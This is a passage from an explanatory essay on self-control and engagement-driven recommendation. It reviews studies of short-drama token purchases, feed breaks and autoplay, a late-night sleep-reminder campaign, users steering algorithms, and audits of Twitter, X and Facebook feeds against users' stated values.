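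The diner's willingness to give something up to have the chips taken off the menu reveals a temptation that the meal alone would not. With t = 2, the diner eats the salad, as would someone who felt no temptation. With t = 4, the diner eats the chips, as would someone who thought chips were the better food. Neither of those other people would give up anything to have the chips removed.

The diner with t = 2 would give up 2 units for a menu without chips, because that is the effort of resisting them. The diner with t = 4 would give up 3, because that is the loss from eating chips instead of salad. Above t = 3, the diner gives in, so more temptation does not raise this amount. The amount people would give up for a smaller menu therefore measures temptation only in those who resist it.

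People do choose to limit their own options on their phones. In an experiment, Allcott and colleagues offered some participants a tool for limiting their own daily use of social media apps. The research institute Brookings reports that 89% of them used it without being required or paid to, and that it persistently reduced their social media use. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment, which is stronger evidence of temptation because many people might try a free tool out of curiosity.

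A lack of interest in such tools would be harder to interpret. It could mean that people feel no temptation, or that they are naive and don't expect to need help. People may also prefer a short menu because a long one is tiring to read.

### Inferring viewing plans from a price list

The Princeton economist Renjie Bao found a setting in which people reveal their plans without anyone asking. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied a US platform for short dramas, which are soap-opera-like series made for phones. Its most popular drama has 80 episodes of about one minute each. The first nine are free, and viewers unlock the rest one by one with tokens, which they buy in four non-refundable packages:

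| Package | Episodes covered, on average | Price per episode | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 | 7.5 | $0.67 | 34% |
| $9.99 | 16.6 | $0.60 | 36% |
| $19.99 | 36.7 | $0.54 | 20% |
| $29.99 | 81.5 | $0.37 | 11% |

A viewer who plans to finish the series should buy the largest package. Someone who buys the smallest presumably plans to watch only seven or eight more episodes. One viewer bought the smallest package repeatedly and finished the series in a single night. With packages of average size, finishing the series this way takes ten purchases and costs $49.90 instead of $29.99.

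Bao analysed 11,512 US viewers, about three-quarters of whom never paid. Judging by their first purchase, paying viewers planned to watch 28 episodes on average, but they watched 51 (82.1% more). About 39% of them spent more than they needed to, and overpayment averaged $5.51 across all paying viewers. Of those who bought the smallest package between episodes 10 and 70, only 31% stopped when it ran out.

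A viewer who is unsure about a series might sensibly start with a small package, even at a higher price per episode. To account for this, Bao calculated how much viewers would have saved if they had replaced a $4.99 purchase with a $9.99 one and watched the same number of episodes. For purchases made between episodes 40 and 70, the larger package would have saved them between $0.20 and $2.62 on average. About half of the purchases in this comparison were made between episodes 10 and 20. There, the larger package would have cost viewers $1.72 more on average, because some of them soon stopped watching.

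Bao treats these figures as a lower bound on overpayment, since the averages include people who were right to be cautious. Even so, they suggest that part of the 82.1% gap reflects reasonable caution. The evidence of poor self-control is strongest for the smaller group who were still buying small packages halfway through the series, when they knew it well. Tight budgets are an unlikely explanation, because more than 90% of viewers did all their watching in one or two sittings.

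### Temptation that renews itself

Bao explains the pattern with a model in which temptation applies only to the next few minutes of viewing, a period called the temptation horizon. Suppose each minute of a drama is worth 6 cents less to a viewer than the outside option, but temptation adds 10 cents to each of the next two minutes. Those two minutes each seem worth 4 cents more than the outside option, and all later ones 6 cents less, so the viewer plans to watch for two minutes and stop.

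After the first episode, however, the horizon has moved forward by a minute, and the next two episodes again seem worthwhile, so the viewer keeps postponing the planned stop. If they watch all 80 episodes, they lose $4.80 worth of time, in addition to what they paid.

Longer episodes would protect this viewer. A four-minute episode would seem worth 4 × (−6) + 2 × 10 = −4 cents, so the viewer would not start it. Short episodes do the most harm when they are shorter than the temptation horizon, because each decision then covers only minutes that look attractive. Across 353 dramas on the platform, where the average completion rate was 11.4%, each extra minute of episode length was associated with a completion rate about 2.4 percentage points lower. This fits the model, although dramas with longer episodes may differ in other ways.

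The size of the package a viewer buys also indicates the length of the horizon. A viewer tempted by the next five minutes buys the smallest package, while one tempted by the next half-hour buys a larger one. The newest version of the study estimates an average horizon of 11.2 minutes, according to its abstract in *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

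The estimated horizon has changed a good deal between drafts. It was 4.7 minutes in Bao's April 2025 draft and 6.6 minutes in the September 2025 draft, which also found that the estimate would be 54.5% higher if a fifth of viewers were sophisticated. All of these horizons are much longer than one episode and much shorter than the series, as the argument requires, but a regulator could not use them to choose an exact time limit.

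### Longer units, limits and breaks

Bao used the estimated model to simulate several changes to the platform. Bao (2026), in slides for *Just One More Clip*, reports these results per viewer, including those who never pay:

| Change | Viewer's gain or loss | Platform's profit | Share who buy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.25 | $5.32 | 23% |
| Remove the $4.99 package | $0.21 | $4.01 | 14% |
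| Default limit, $0.50 to opt out | $0.06 | $3.87 | 18% |
| Five-minute break at each purchase | −$0.07 | $4.61 | 20% |

Removing the smallest package makes viewers commit to about 17 episodes at a time, so those tempted by only the next few don't buy. The default limit restricts viewers to the free episodes and those covered by their first purchase, unless they opt out before they start. Viewers who expect to watch only a few more episodes see no reason to pay for an option they don't plan to use, so the limit stops them where they had intended to stop. The break lets some of the temptation pass before viewers decide whether to buy.

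In the September 2025 draft, Bao also simulated longer episodes. Merging the paid episodes into seven-minute ones raised the average viewer's surplus from $0.21 to $0.30 and reduced the loss caused by temptation by 17%.

The 2025 version estimates that the average viewer gains $0.21 from the drama as it is, while the 2026 version estimates a loss of $0.25. Their estimates of the changes' effects are closer. Removing the smallest package raised surplus by $0.58 in the 2025 version and $0.46 in the 2026 version, and a five-minute break raised it by $0.21 and $0.18, respectively.

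These results come from simulations that depend on the model's assumptions about viewers. The model assumes that a five-minute break shortens the temptation horizon by five minutes, an effect nobody has measured on this platform. It counts temptation as a mistake, so the pull of the next episode adds nothing to a viewer's welfare. It also assumes that viewers are naive about their future temptation, because the purchase data cannot show how much they foresee.

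The last assumption matters for policy because a viewer who knows their own weakness might buy small packages on purpose, to make themselves stop and decide more often, much as the owner of the smart pantry kept only small bags of Doritos in the house. Repeated small purchases would then still be evidence of temptation, but removing the smallest package would take away a means of self-control.

Bao also applies the model to TikTok and estimates that temptation costs its US users $10.2 billion a month. That is about $122 billion a year for one app, or six times what Allcott and colleagues estimate for all social media. Bao assumes that each user watches an hour of video a day and has the same tastes and temptations as the drama's viewers. The gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on either for the size of the problem.

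### Breaks and autoplay as experiments

Most feeds are free, so they have no record of users' plans like the one token packages provide. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform can instead learn from changes to its interface. In the session model, a break returns control to the reflective self, and the user then continues if still interested or leaves if they have had enough.

A break could reveal a large difference between the contented and hooked users from the earlier example, whose ordinary sessions look identical. When either user reaches a fifth item, they have a 20% chance of leaving straight after it. Suppose the platform inserts a break at that point, and the break always returns control to the reflective self. The contented user then leaves 25% of the time and the hooked user 99.9% of the time, because by the fifth item the contented user still wants more in three sessions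 out of four, while the hooked user almost never does.

Autoplay has the opposite effect, because it removes a moment when the reflective self could have stepped in. If it raises moreishness, p, by 0.1, the average session grows by 0.14 items when p starts at 0.1, but by 1.7 items when p starts at 0.7. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a platform that introduces autoplay and finds that viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos. The platform might reasonably conclude that the gossip is more moreish.

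They also suggest tracking how many users add break reminders to their own feeds. If that number rises as the platform optimizes for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. Adding a reminder is also an advance choice, since people set it up before they need it.

### What the platform has to know first

All these inferences require the platform to know how the change affects users. If the hooked user swiped past the break 15 times out of 16 without thinking, they would leave 25% of the time, the same rate as a contented user who considers every break. A platform that assumed its breaks always made users think would conclude that its content was harmless.

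A platform can also make the opposite mistake. If a break is irritating enough, contented users leave too, and the platform wrongly concludes that its content is moreish. Autoplay might increase viewing of gossip more than science only because science viewers want to pick the next video themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a platform cannot answer such questions from the data alone. The inference depends on an assumption about what a change affects and what it doesn't, like the exclusion restrictions economists use.

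Designers can misjudge which version of an intervention users will prefer. For *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) built an app that periodically interrupts short videos, and tested it in a laboratory with 84 people. Depending on the version, the app showed viewers a live camera image of themselves, a selfie, their own name or a black screen. The interruptions helped people stop watching voluntarily. Kim and Kim intended the black screen as a control condition, but participants wanted to use it more than any other version. In interviews, participants said they preferred their faint reflection in the dark screen to the camera image.

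### The sleep reminder that increased late-night use

The session model also assumes that the content stays the same when the interface changes, which may not be true of a feed that learns from its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one of them had appeared in the user's feed.

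Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and their total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher, although the platform had stopped promoting the reminders. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign were unaffected.

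Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to the recommender's feedback loop. Suppose that someone enjoys celebrity videos but the system has underestimated how much, so it rarely shows them any and they have little chance to correct the estimate. The campaign then puts a video in their feed in which a celebrity asks people to leave. They watch it, and the system records this as interest and recommends more celebrity videos and similar entertainment, which may keep them there longer.

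The changes in users' feeds fit this account. The shares of celebrity, games, anime and sport videos rose, while the shares of books and news fell. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most, and the changes persisted after the campaign ended.

This evidence is indirect, and the shifts were small. Games, which gained the most, went from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%. Shifts this small may not be enough to raise late-night use by nearly 15%. The extra use may instead have caused some of them, if people who stay up later see more of whatever is popular at that hour. In almost every category, users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown. Better recommendations would explain this, but so would anything else that made people more eager to watch.

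The reminder was itself an appealing video, and it may have changed what the feed offered afterwards. A platform that treated it as a simple break could therefore misread the rise in use as a sign that its content was not moreish. To isolate the effect of a break, a platform could use a blank screen and keep users' responses to it out of the recommender's training data.

Luo and colleagues see the extra use as a sign that the recommender had learned to match content to users better. That interpretation relies on revealed preference. They measured what people watched and for how long, but not how they slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up. In the session model, more viewing at 3 a.m. could equally be a longer overrun.

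Breaks can increase later use even if the recommender learns nothing from them. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest runs down with use and recovers during breaks. They borrow ecologists' predator-prey equations, with use as the predator and interest as the prey. A platform that recommends content without pause exhausts the interest that brings people back. In this model, some breaks raise the long-run rate of use if, at full interest, recommendations boost use at more than twice the rate at which it would otherwise decline.

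Saig and Rosenfeld's algorithm schedules breaks to maximize long-term engagement, not reflective utility, so a platform could adopt it without serving the reflective self any better. Their model also gives a platform another reason to be careful about when it measures a break's effect. Use in the following weeks may rise because interest has recovered or because the recommender has changed the feed, so the number of people who leave at the break itself is a better measure for the session model.

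## Can users steer an engagement-driven algorithm toward what they value?

Users can also change their behaviour so that the platform recommends something else. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) surveyed participants after an experiment with a music player the team had built. Nearly half said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms to influence later recommendations. Some ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it.

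Users need patience to give up something enjoyable now for better recommendations later. Shirali calculates how far ahead a user has to plan for this sacrifice to be worthwhile.

### A game in which users move first

In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to engage, and the impulsive self decides for how long. An "item" is everything the user consumes before the reflective self next decides, so it can include several songs or videos. Each item has an average reward, r, which accounts for how long the user is likely to spend on it. Refusing an item brings a reward of zero.

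In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose the singer's songs (item a) keep them listening for 20 minutes on average and are worth 0.8, while calm music (item b) keeps them listening for 10 minutes and is worth 1. For people who are listening to relax, the singer's songs are both more engaging and more rewarding. The same person may listen while working in the afternoon and to relax in the evening.

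The platform tries to maximize listening time but does not know which kind of listener it has. Shirali models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The users commit first, by settling on how often they will accept each kind of item, whereas in most such models the platform does. The algorithm has access to these acceptance rates and uses them to update its estimate of who is listening after every acceptance or refusal. In equilibrium, neither group of listeners could do better by adopting different habits.

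### Refusal as a signal and a sacrifice

If working listeners always accept the singer's songs, the platform gets 20 minutes from each such recommendation and only 10 from calm music, so it has no reason to recommend calm music. To change this, listeners have to accept the singer's songs less than half the time, which brings the average below 10 minutes per recommendation. In general, to steer the platform from a (here, the singer's songs) to b (calm music), users must accept a at a rate lower than the length of engagement with b divided by the length of engagement with a.

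Refusing also reveals who is listening, because relaxing listeners always accept the singer. But each refusal costs a working listener 0.8.

Ideally, the platform knows that enough listeners would refuse the singer. It then does best by starting everyone on calm music, so nobody has to refuse anything. Shirali's condition for this is that the working listeners' share of the audience, multiplied by their engagement with b, is at least as large as the margin by which everyone else's behaviour favours a.

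This condition can be demanding. Suppose relaxing listeners accept everything. If the platform considers only the current recommendation, it starts with calm music when at least half its listeners are working. If it plans ahead and gives each recommendation 90% of the weight of the one before, Shirali's formulas imply that about 91% of listeners have to be working before it starts with calm music. When the platform tries the singer first, a working listener refuses once and the platform switches, but a relaxing listener gives it 10 extra minutes every time, so a few relaxing listeners are enough to make trying the singer worthwhile.

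Real recommenders may be harder for people with unusual tastes to steer, because they estimate each user's preferences partly from other people's behaviour. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a recommender that works from a simplified summary of everyone's ratings. If a minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's, the summary can omit those tastes entirely, and the recommender then shows the minority popular items even though its members rate everything honestly.

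In their model, a group of majority users can correct this by deliberately engaging with a niche item, enough for the recommender to detect the minority's tastes but not so much that it misclassifies them as members of the minority. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 platform users, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

### The critical horizon

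When there are too few working listeners to change what the platform recommends first, it starts with the singer's songs. A working listener can keep accepting these songs, which are worth 0.8 each, or refuse once and get calm music from then on. Over N recommendations, accepting is worth 0.8 × N and refusing is worth N − 1, so refusing is better only if N is greater than 5.

Shirali derives the same threshold for a user who discounts the future instead of counting a fixed number of steps. If each reward has γ times the weight of the one before, always accepting a is worth r(a)/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth γ × r(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better if γ exceeds r(a)/r(b). The user's effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so the condition becomes

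1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

With rewards of 1 and 0.8, the right-hand side is 1/0.2, or 5 steps. Over 100 recommendations, a user who refuses once gets a total reward of 99, while one who never refuses gets 80. A user with a horizon shorter than 5 steps accepts the singer every time, which also maximizes engagement. So although users formally lead this game, those who do not plan far enough ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective.

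The threshold rises as the two items get closer in value. If the singer's songs were worth 0.95, the listener would need a horizon of 20 steps. If the songs had negative value, so that the listener preferred silence, even the most impatient user would refuse them, because refusing would mean giving up nothing of value. The model therefore describes mediocre content crowding out better content. It cannot explain why people accept content that leaves them worse off than the outside option, because it assumes that the reflective self makes every decision to engage.

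### What an extra click can do

Shirali then lets users send the algorithm a signal that takes a little effort, such as clicking a button to show disinterest. Working listeners can now reveal themselves by clicking the button instead of refusing the singer outright, and they still accept the singer slightly less than half the time.

With a click that costs 0.1, the first recommendation is worth about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 to them, instead of nothing. Every later one is worth 1. Over N recommendations, signalling is worth N − 0.7 and always accepting is worth 0.8 × N, so signalling is better if N is greater than 3.5. If k is the length of engagement with b divided by the length of engagement with a, and the click costs c, the general threshold is

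(r(b) − k × r(a) + c)/(r(b) − r(a)).

The result applies when the platform chooses the first item, when other users' behaviour leads it to start with a, and when the click costs less than k × r(a), which is 0.4 here. A more expensive click is worse than simply refusing. The table shows the planning horizon that a working listener needs:

| Cost of the click | Singer holds them twice as long as calm music | Singer holds them ten times as long |
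|---|---|---|
| No button | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 5 (not worth clicking) |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 5 (not worth clicking) |

The button helps least when the listener is most tempted. It gives the algorithm information but does not change its goal of maximizing engagement, so the listener still has to make the singer less engaging than calm music. If the singer keeps them listening ten times as long as calm music does, they have to refuse the singer at least nine times out of ten, and the click spares them very little effort.

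The signal can work even if sending it takes no effort. Listeners who are relaxing have no reason to click the button, since it would only bring them calm music. A platform that wanted to help its users would therefore make the button as easy to use as possible. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok's "Not Interested" button is in the share menu, or appears when the user presses and holds a video.

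They tested the "Not Interested" button with automated accounts. Some first watched cooking videos until the feed had adapted to them, then behaved in different ways over the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if the accounts kept watching it, 16% if they skipped it, and 4.75% if they watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos.

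This is better than Shirali's model would predict. An algorithm that maximized only engagement would keep recommending cooking to an account that watched every cooking video, whatever the account clicked afterwards. TikTok's recommender presumably gives the button some weight separate from engagement, or treats it as a sign that the user will soon lose interest.

But the effect often didn't last. Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts skip a topic for 200 videos and then start watching it again. These accounts then received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping, in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. The topic came back less often when accounts had used "Not Interested" instead of skipping. Someone who has really changed their mind would welcome the videos' return, but someone who gave in on a bad evening has to start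 steering again.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In Shirali's game, a single refusal is enough to make the platform switch because the algorithm is given everyone's habits, including that relaxing listeners never refuse the singer. Real users also refuse recommendations for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. Suppose one listener in ten is working, and relaxing listeners refuse the singer one time in five for such reasons. A refusal then raises the probability that the listener is working from 10% to only 36%. If the platform waited for two refusals before switching, the listener would get N − 2 instead of N − 1, and the threshold would double to 10 steps.

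Shirali also assumes that users know the reward of each kind of item. Someone who has rarely heard calm music at work would have to find out whether it is worth the sacrifice. The model has only two kinds of item, so rejecting one amounts to asking for the other. On a platform with thousands of topics, rejecting an item gives little indication of what the user wants instead. Both complications would probably lengthen the planning horizon that users need.

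Other simplifications could make steering look easier or harder than it is. Shirali's algorithm learns from whether users engage but not from how long they stay, which real platforms also record. If people who were working tended to turn the singer off sooner than people who were relaxing, the platform could identify them without any refusals. The model also leaves out how creators would respond.

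The exact thresholds are therefore less informative than the factors they depend on: how similar the items are in value, how much more engaging the tempting item is, and how other users behave.

Shirali suggests that the model also applies to chatbots that earn money from use. A student may benefit from a long educational conversation, but a therapy chatbot that mostly offers validation may keep a client talking for weeks while delaying their progress. An engineer who wants a quick answer is in the same position as the working listener but, unlike the listener, can tell the chatbot to keep its answers short.

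### Asking in words

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, bring this option to ordinary recommenders. A user can type a request such as "Never recommend me war movies", and the system ranks items by

score = (engagement score) + w × (match with the request),

where w is the weight the system gives to requests.

Unlike a refusal or a click in Shirali's game, a request changes what the algorithm maximizes. Suppose the singer's songs have an engagement score of 2 and calm music has a score of 1. If the working listener asks for calm music, the singer's songs have a match score of 0 and calm music has a match score of 1. The algorithm then recommends calm music whenever w is above 1. The listener gives up nothing and does not have to plan ahead.

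Estimating the match is the difficult part. A large language model could judge how well each item fits a request, but running it on every item would take too much computation for a platform with millions of them. Carroll and colleagues used a language model to judge matches for 220,000 simulated requests about films, then trained a faster system to imitate those judgments. This system converts each request and each film into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It can prepare the films' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one quick calculation by a language model. In practice, the researchers combined each film's rank on engagement with its rank on the match, because this worked better than adding the raw scores.

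They tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and another eight with the same filters plus written requests. The order varied between participants. The first four rows of the table are average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
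| Ease of controlling recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ability to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort needed | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant, but the others were, so participants gained control without a significant drop in engagement. But marking a film "Interested" is a fairly deliberate act, closer to adding it to a queue than to watching it on a tired evening. The study did not measure what participants later watched or whether they were glad they had watched it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that Letterboxd users tend to be film enthusiasts, who may find it easier than most people to describe what they want.

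The result also depends on w, which the researchers set to 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, as their description suggests, the request counted about 200 times as much as engagement. A commercial platform might choose a very different weight. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set such weights through A/B tests. In the music example, any w large enough to help the working listener would halve the engagement from each recommendation, so a platform that tested only for engagement would reject it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the platform could let users set the weight.

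Large platforms already accept written requests. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe in their own words what they want to see (Trattner 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Meta says it combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next, which is the situation of someone with two selves. On Threads, another Meta service, a request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. This suits someone following a news event, but a person trying to avoid gossip for good would have to keep renewing the request.

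### Who remembers to ask?

Controls of this kind require initiative rather than patience, and users may not have much of either. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, studied 15 people who used YouTube Shorts with a browser extension for ten days. All could state what they wanted more or less of. For eight participants, the extension also asked short questions during browsing and suggested new preferences based on what they watched. The other seven had to take the initiative.

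Participants who received prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The seven who did not receive prompts made one refinement in total, an average of 0.14. Content that participants wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with prompts and 20.3% without.

The extension also steered participants' feeds for them. It simulated viewing that matched their stated preferences, so that YouTube's recommender would learn from it, and inserted or removed videos directly. In Shirali's terms, software sent the signals and the user did not have to give anything up. For participants without prompts, this process ran only when they started it, which they did less than twice each on average. The difference between the feeds therefore reflects both the prompts and the automatic steering. The sample was also small and drawn from a university.

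People may also need help working out what to ask for. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on participants' stated preferences with a baseline feed. When an interview drew out those preferences, participants chose the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. When participants specified their preferences manually, they chose the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, which was not a significant difference.

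Even with prompts, participants in Barua and colleagues' study mostly asked for more or less of particular topics and rarely mentioned compulsive use or the feed's pace. A user can therefore get a feed full of topics they chose and still find it hard to stop watching.

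## Do real feeds promote what users value less?

Users who train, mute and instruct their feeds evidently want something different from what they get by default. To learn how far engagement and value diverge on a working platform, though, researchers have to measure both for the same users and content. The sleep-reminder experiment, for example, can't show this because it measured only use.

Researchers can show divergence between engagement and value with one comparison, by finding an available feed that is less engaging than the current one but worth more to users. Alignment is harder to establish, because there may be a better feed that nobody has tried. Inversion is harder still, because researchers would have to show that value falls as engagement rises across all the content users would accept. Comparing two feeds gives only two points, which isn't enough to rule out that value rises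 with engagement at first and falls later.

A simpler test is to compare the feed with a random pick from the content users would accept. Under inversion, the engagement maximizer picks the worst of that content, so users would do better with the random pick. If they don't, that would be evidence against inversion.

### Tweets that people want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter with 806 US users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, and also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

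Overall, users preferred the engagement-ranked tweets by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the chronological timeline would be rated higher than one from the engagement-ranked timeline about 55% of the time.

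Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked timeline. So for tweets as a whole, people slightly preferred the more engaging timeline, the opposite of what inversion predicts. The political tweets are evidence of divergence, although Twitter measured time on the whole platform, not time spent on political tweets.

The political tweets the algorithm selected expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.75 standard deviations), which may be why people wanted fewer of them. Across all topics, the tweets it selected left readers angrier but also happier.

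Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline for each participant, using the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked timeline, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the participant's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common in both timelines.

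Nobody used this third timeline, so its effect on time spent is unknown. It also drew on very few tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform that ranked all its content by stated preference might get different results.

### Values, likes and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with users' general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. In autumn 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model labelled the posts with 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and participants said how much each value mattered to them.

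Posts from the accounts people followed tended to express the values that mattered more to them (average correlation 0.30). But when the algorithm chose among those posts, it tended to promote the values that mattered less to them (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

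The negative correlation is weak, and people can benefit from reading a post that expresses values they don't share. The result is therefore better evidence that the algorithm departs from users' values than that it promotes the posts they would find least worthwhile.

Participants mostly liked and reposted content that matched their stated values. Their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. The finding about replies complicates the earlier suggestion that platforms should put more trust in deliberate actions, since writing a reply takes more thought than pressing "like". It also contrasts with the earlier study of Twitter notifications, which estimated that users valued 93% of those they replied to.

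Replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 interactions Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight even if every other interaction were a like. This could explain why the algorithm promotes content that conflicts with users' values, but the explanation is tentative because the sample is small and includes only about 65 replies.

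### Articles that people would ideally read

The Twitter and X studies observed existing algorithms. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two algorithms and randomly assigned people to them. They trained the algorithms on answers from 898 people, who said how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to.

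In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now and how likely they were to save it for later. From these ratings, one algorithm predicted which of ten other articles each person would actually most want to read, and the other predicted which they would ideally most want to read. Participants received one of these two recommendations or a random one. They could choose the recommended article or a random one from the set, but everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they chose.

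The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms disagreed. The middle four rows are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Would use the service again | 3.3 | 3.5 |
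| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

This experiment gives the clearest evidence in any of these studies that choice and value diverge, because it was randomized and measured both. The ideal-preference algorithm was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the actual-preference algorithm was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. But people also enjoyed the actual-preference articles more, so the result depends on treating "better off" and "time well spent" as better measures of value than enjoyment.

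The experiment also provides evidence against inversion. Recommendations based on actual preferences did better than random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off. The test is not strict, because participants would presumably have refused some of the random articles outside the experiment. Still, their actual preferences were a useful guide to which articles they would be glad to have read.

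Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so the experiment probably overstates how often the two conflict. Even so, if the three groups were about equal in size, the two algorithms picked the same article as best for roughly four in ten people.

Each person received only one recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how either algorithm would affect the length of a visit. The benefits to the company are also uncertain, because people only said what they would pay and whether they would return, without actually paying or returning.

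### Algorithms trained on quick decisions

If people's quick decisions differ from their considered ones, an algorithm trained on the quick ones should serve them worse. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* using favouritism towards one's own group, a bias that people may act on without endorsing.

In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a selection of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names were unrelated to the films' quality. Some participants had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

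Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger who recommended it belonged to their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

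A second experiment, with 753 white men, produced a similar gap between the algorithms (3.3 and 1.9 places), but the men's own choices do not explain it. They favoured their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when unhurried, and neither figure was statistically significant. Agan and colleagues note that an algorithm averages out much of the noise in individual choices, and that ranking can turn a slight preference into a difference of several places. This explains why a bias might be easier to detect in the rankings than in the choices, but not why the rushed data produced more bias.

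The Facebook audit mentioned earlier was part of the same project. Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 US users and asked how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where they interviewed 200 people and compared Hindus with Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places.

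Facebook's friend suggestions showed no such bias. The US data rule out a difference of more than 0.19 places, though the Indian data are consistent with one of up to 0.84. Users reported thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to interact with, which fits the theory. But the two tools differ in many other ways, and for friend suggestions the interviewers asked a different question: how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted to befriend them.

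The bias in the main feed is a form of divergence, because Facebook ranked some posts below others that users wanted less. It falls well short of inversion, because on the whole users wanted to see higher-ranked posts more than lower-ranked ones.

Ranking by stated preference would reduce favouritism in Facebook's feed, but in the Twitter audit it removed tweets by political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect would not remove it.

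### Consuming what one does not want

In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) study what they call tolerance, a common experience in which someone opens a recommended item out of curiosity, realizes they don't want it, and keeps going for a while anyway.

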